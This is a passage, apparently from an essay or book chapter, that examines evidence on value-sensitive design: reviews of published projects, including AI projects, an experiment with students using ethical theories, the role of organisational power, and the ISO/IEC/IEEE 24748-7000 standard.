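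Users may not notice a change in ranking, whoever chooses it. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. As with Buffalo, the participants had at least agreed to take part in a study, but people whose platform quietly adopted the same ranking would not have.

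## What reviews of published projects show about the method

The ranking experiments tested particular designs. To judge value-sensitive design as a method, researchers have to look at what happens when many different teams use it, and several have done so by reviewing published projects.

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched four online libraries for papers published from 1996 to 2016 and added those listed on the website of Friedman's laboratory. They found 229 papers and could read 219. In 17 of these, a team developed a technology using the method's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Of the rest, 106 came from related fields and used none of the three investigations, 63 only analysed particular values, 22 developed individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions to the method.

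These 17 include the Mozilla cookie project, the code-sharing system at a software company and a web page for browsing UrbanSim's results, but not the studies of the office screen or heart implants. A paper that only analyses a value can still be useful, but it cannot show how work on one part of the method leads to changes in the others.

### What the 17 projects reported

| What the published account includes | Projects, out of 17 |
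|---|---|
| Empirical methods described well enough to repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits for stakeholders | 9 |
| Demographic data on the people who took part | 7 |
| Recognition that values might conflict | 7 |
| Iteration between the investigations | 4 |
| A specific way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured way of handling value tensions | 1 |

The low figure for stakeholders is the most troubling, because attention to indirect stakeholders is one of the method's main aims. One team held a brainstorming session, another read earlier research and interviewed people, and the code-sharing team sorted people by how they would interact with the system. Many of the others named only broad groups. If a team lists "patients" without explaining how it chose that group, readers can't check whom it missed.

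The code-sharing team was also the only one to describe a structured method, called value dams and flows, for handling value tensions. Six other teams recognised possible tensions, but Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how these teams had resolved them. The remaining ten teams did not explicitly mention any tensions.

Nine teams studied people between the conceptual and the technical work, and one began with people. The other seven went straight from concepts to technology and consulted people afterwards. Four of the ten teams that consulted people before the technical work reported going back to revise something, but none of the other seven did. The numbers are small, but going back to revise matters most when people can first object only after the team has built something.

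These counts measure what teams wrote down. A conference paper has little room for abandoned prototypes, so some teams probably revised their work without mentioning it. The review would also have missed unpublished projects inside companies. The researchers who conducted the review have their own approach to values in engineering, which competes somewhat with Friedman's, but they list the order of investigations for each project so that others can check it.

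Friedman or Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers, including three of the four that reported iteration, but the review does not discuss this. Searching the laboratory's own website may have tilted the sample towards their work. Even so, by 2016 there was little published evidence of how the full method worked for people who had not learned it from its developers.

### The same gaps in projects on AI

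Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer did a similar review of AI projects in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*. They searched a large research database for abstracts containing the method's name and found 474 publications from 2000 to 2024. They kept 37 that applied at least one of the three investigations to an AI system, such as a drone, a chatbot or software that supports doctors' decisions.

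Of the 37 studies, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three. An earlier systematic review by Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) found that researchers often neglect the technical investigation. Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI, but they found that many descriptions of the technical work were vague, with phrases such as "technical analyses" and little detail about what the researchers did.

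The reviewers counted only one study that reported iteration, and they call the lack of it striking. The figure is probably too low, because elsewhere in the review they describe several teams that tested prototypes on users or designers and then refined them, which most people would call iteration. They may have counted only teams that repeated a whole investigation. They also excluded studies that extended or altered the method, which would have left out researchers who had noticed its gaps and tried to close them.

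Autonomy appeared in 17 of the studies and privacy in 15. Universal usability, which is on Friedman's list of 13 values, appeared in none. Researchers took values from the literature or their own moral views more often than from the people they studied. This fits the complaint by Le Dantec and colleagues that projects start from preconceived values, but it does not show that Friedman's list caused the pattern. If the list had caused it, universal usability should have appeared in at least one study.

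### Judging a product and judging a method

The reviews show how often teams follow the method's steps, but not whether following them helps. After a workshop of 41 researchers in Leiden in 2016, Friedman and colleagues drew up a research agenda in which Friedman and Pieter Vermaas discuss how to find out. They say that early projects such as the Mozilla browser showed only that the method was possible, and that researchers should now ask how to do it well and what effects it has. This question came up rather late, since evaluating the method was not among the 15 challenges for it that Friedman and David Hendry had published in 2015.

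Friedman and Vermaas want a collection of projects that includes failures, because researchers who promote a design method usually gather only its successes. Suppose that 50 teams use value-sensitive design and 50 similar teams do not, and that 20 products in each group support the value their designers intended. The method has made no difference, but if only its successful users publish, readers will see 20 successes and no failures.

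Friedman and Vermaas point out that a project can fail because of the method, but also because the designer was unskilled, or because the team applied the method badly or chose the wrong thing to build.

The method can work by revealing a product's shortcomings. Through an empirical investigation, Friedman's team learned that the office screen did no more for people's heart rates than a covered window, so in that respect the product was disappointing. UrbanSim, by contrast, succeeded as software because planning agencies adopted it, but its adoption does not show whether analysing fairness and democracy made it better than a simulation built by equally good programmers without that analysis.

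Friedman and Vermaas suggest several ways to evaluate the method as a whole. Researchers could show that it delivers designs that support moral values in many fields, that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of standard design, that it succeeds where standard design has failed, or that it convinces particular audiences. Only comparing how acceptable stakeholders find the results of the two methods would provide strong evidence. A team that succeeds where another failed has usually learned from the failure, whatever method it uses, and a method that does not work can still convince an audience. Even acceptance is an imperfect measure, because people may accept a design whose harms they don't understand, as the research on cookie consent suggests.

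Any such evaluation would also have to continue once the product is in use. According to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, it can be hard to predict whether a technology that supports a value in theory will do so in practice, even when stakeholders agree that the value is important.

### An experiment with ethical theories

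A study of students in Vienna comes closest to comparing a value-based method with ordinary practice. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the values that students identified using a product roadmap with those identified using three ethical theories. Companies widely use product roadmaps, which are plans of the features they intend to add over time, based on their customers, their competitors and expected advances in technology. Bednar and Spiekermann knew of no earlier comparison of this kind in information systems.

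The participants were 71 master's students with training in both computing and business. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in 18 teams, mostly pairs, on a service that connects patients with recommended doctors. All of them first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap. They then had six hours on ethical theory and analysed the same product again from three perspectives.

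For utilitarianism, the students listed benefits and harms to everyone affected. For virtue ethics, they considered how the product might change people's character, such as whether patients who can always reach a doctor online would become impatient. For deontology, the ethics of duty, they listed personal principles that the product might undermine or ought to support. They then proposed features in response to each value. The table gives averages per student or team, and the figures for the ethical analyses exclude ideas that a student had already put in the roadmap.

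| Measure | Roadmap | Ethical analyses, new ideas only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involved a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Broad types of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The kinds of values changed as well. In the roadmaps, 62% of value ideas were technical, such as ease of use and security. In the ethical analyses, only 5% were technical and 51% concerned individuals, such as their free time or control over their lives. Students also thought of the couriers' exhaustion and the teddy bear's effect on a child's creativity.

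It is less clear that the theories themselves produced these results. The students made one roadmap but three ethical analyses, so they had three more chances to think of value ideas. Each ethical analysis added an average of 5.9 ideas, only slightly more than the 5.4 in the roadmap. Utilitarianism added 9.3, virtue ethics 5.9 and deontology 2.5. These figures do not rank the theories fairly, because later analyses were harder once the students had listed the obvious ideas. But they suggest that much of the threefold increase came from asking the students to think again.

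The instructions differed too. Participants were asked for harms in the utilitarian analysis, but about technology, competitors and users' needs in the roadmap. Nobody listed a harm without being asked, which is useful to know because many companies plan with such roadmaps. To show that ethical theory helps, however, Bednar and Spiekermann would have needed a group told only to list everything that might go wrong.

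The results for stakeholders suggest that a plain instruction can lead students to consider more groups. Students working on the telemedicine service had to list direct and indirect stakeholders before they started their roadmaps. Their roadmaps mentioned 3.9 groups on average, compared with 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear, though the product and the teamwork may explain part of the difference. Even these students never mentioned society or the public in their roadmaps, despite mentioning them 20 times in the ethical analyses, so listing stakeholders first did not make the roadmaps complete.

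All the students made the roadmap first and did the ethical analyses some weeks later, when they knew the product better. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order calls for caution. They tried to correct for it by ignoring repeated ideas, which makes the larger number of ideas in the ethical analyses more impressive. But this correction can inflate the ethical analyses' originality score, because they measured originality by how few other students had the same idea. If a student mentioned privacy both times, that common idea lowered the roadmap's score but wasn't counted in the score for ethics. The reported doubling of originality, from 0.30 to 0.60, is therefore probably too large.

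Only 1.1% of the value ideas in the ethical analyses concerned the environment, even though a smart toy eventually becomes electronic waste. Friedman's list of 13 values includes environmental sustainability and might have reminded the students of it. People without a list also forget some values, although critics may be right that such lists narrow people's thinking.

The study compared ideas rather than finished products, and a team could think of 20 values without building any of them into its product. It also tested an ethical procedure other than Friedman's. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that people who are asked structured moral questions notice problems that an ordinary roadmap leaves out. A better experiment would randomly assign students to use ethical theories, Friedman's method or a simple checklist, and give each group the same amount of time.

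### From noticing a harm to acting on it

After each analysis, the students also had to say whether they would invest in the product. In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, Bednar (2023) reports that about 90% of those working on the courier app or the teddy bear would have invested after making the roadmap. By the final decision, that share had fallen to between 50% and 60%. For the telemedicine service, the share stayed between 61% and 83% throughout.

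Ethical analysis did change some decisions, despite the students' general optimism. Rejections of the app and the teddy bear increased with each analysis, and the decision made after the deontological analysis usually matched the final one. That could be because deontology came last, but it again led to the most rejections in a follow-up study in which separate groups each used one theory. People may be more willing to refuse a product outright when they think about duties than when they list harms and benefits, which they can trade against each other.

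Bednar sees a bias towards new technology in these decisions. About half of the effects that students listed were harmful, yet most students still wanted to invest. This suggests a bias but does not prove one, because harms differ in seriousness and designers can prevent some of them. The students were also not risking any money. Managers with a budget and a launch date might be more cautious about a product's prospects, but they would also have more to lose by listening to an objection.

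### Who has the power to act

A designer may identify a value but be unable to act on it. In the agenda by Friedman and colleagues, Alan Borning, Till Winkler and three other researchers admit that the method's theory and projects "have not directly addressed the issue of power". They say that, with a few exceptions, projects have assumed that the research team, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing.

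This assumption is fairly safe in a university laboratory, where the researchers who analyse the values also decide what to build, but much less safe in a company. Suppose an engineer at a firm selling consent pop-ups wants to put a "reject all" button on the first page. Experiments have shown that leaving it off raises consent by more than 20 percentage points, and the firm's customers pay for consent. The engineer can analyse the values correctly, interview users and build the button in an afternoon, but somebody else decides whether to release it. An employee who keeps raising the matter may also risk a promotion.

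Borning and colleagues distinguish the power to do something from power over other people, and the engineer has only the first. Value-sensitive design encourages teams to study what their organisation rewards, which would at least reveal the problem, but it gives little advice on what to do next. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* quotes Friedman and Hendry as saying that the method is for "researchers, designers, engineers, policy makers" and others who work with technology and society. Of these, policy makers are the best placed to overrule a company. European policy makers did so with their rules on cookies, though firms then found ways around them.

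Power also affects the research, because researchers choose which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. A company that runs software on its own servers can change it at any time. Even if a team builds privacy into a service and documents it carefully, the company may remove it in an automatic update a year later.

Many academic teams did not explain how they had identified stakeholders or resolved tensions, even though the teams mostly controlled their own projects. Lack of time and money is a likelier reason for these omissions than limited power. Several of the AI studies mentioned small samples and the cost of working with stakeholders.

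### From a value to a requirement

Programmers cannot implement a value such as "autonomy" until someone has decided what it requires the software to do. Cociancig and Heuer found that most of the technical investigations in AI studies involved translating values into requirements, but few followed a structured procedure. Some teams used Van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements. Others reported little more than that they had translated the values, and one team conceded that there was usually more than one way to do so.

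In 11 of the 17 earlier projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed, the team took a short cut by matching known features of existing technology to values, such as encryption to security. These teams relied mostly on their own knowledge, although some also used customer reviews, rankings or interviews. Matching is quick and often sensible, but it favours values for which engineers already have a feature. For example, encryption protects a teenager's messages from strangers but doesn't give the teenager privacy from the parent who owns the phone.

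Machine learning makes the step harder. Developers can influence a model's behaviour through the data, the training objective or the treatment of its output, and stakeholders without technical training can't easily tell which of these would serve a value. Some systems also change as they collect more data, so a system that met a requirement at launch may not meet it a year later. The proposals that Cociancig and Heuer collected include features that users can switch off if they disagree with the values behind them. This would give users some control but would not help indirect stakeholders, who have no settings to change.

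The industry section of the 2021 agenda calls for concrete guidance at every stage of development, a better fit with existing engineering practice, and clear responsibilities. It also raises the question of whether companies need a "chief value officer". Such an officer could help the engineer with the "reject all" button, but only if the company gave the officer authority to delay a release.

### Turning a procedure into a standard

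Engineers already follow standards for safety and quality, so a standard for values might reach companies that don't read papers on value-sensitive design. The engineering association IEEE developed one called P7000. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, a "standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design".

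The standard draws on value-based engineering, which Sarah Spiekermann developed. Like value-sensitive design, it considers indirect as well as direct stakeholders and examines values before anyone builds the product. Unlike value-sensitive design, it requires an ethical basis. Teams consider what harms and benefits a product would have if many people used it, how it would affect character in the long term, and which principles they regard as universally important. The students in Vienna answered these three questions. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) add that the approach aims both to avoid harm and to build technology that does people good, whereas much technology assessment aims only to avoid harm.

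This partly answers Manders-Huits's complaint that Friedman's method lacks an ethical theory. But using several theories is more helpful for finding values than for ranking them. The theories disagree about questions such as whether the duty not to record a child's conversations outweighs the benefit of a toy that can call for help, so a team that uses three theories may get three different answers, and someone must then decide.

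Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment is relevant evidence for the standard because it tests the questions used to identify values, but it does not test whether a company that adopts the whole process builds better products. Spiekermann also helped develop the approach she was testing, as Flanagan did with her games, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A company can also complete every step of a process standard, document it and still release a harmful product. An auditor can more easily check whether the team consulted stakeholders than whether it listened to them. But a standard would address one problem the reviews identified, because teams would have to record how they chose stakeholders and derived requirements. If companies published those records, including those from failed products, researchers would have much of the collection of cases that Friedman and Vermaas asked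 for.
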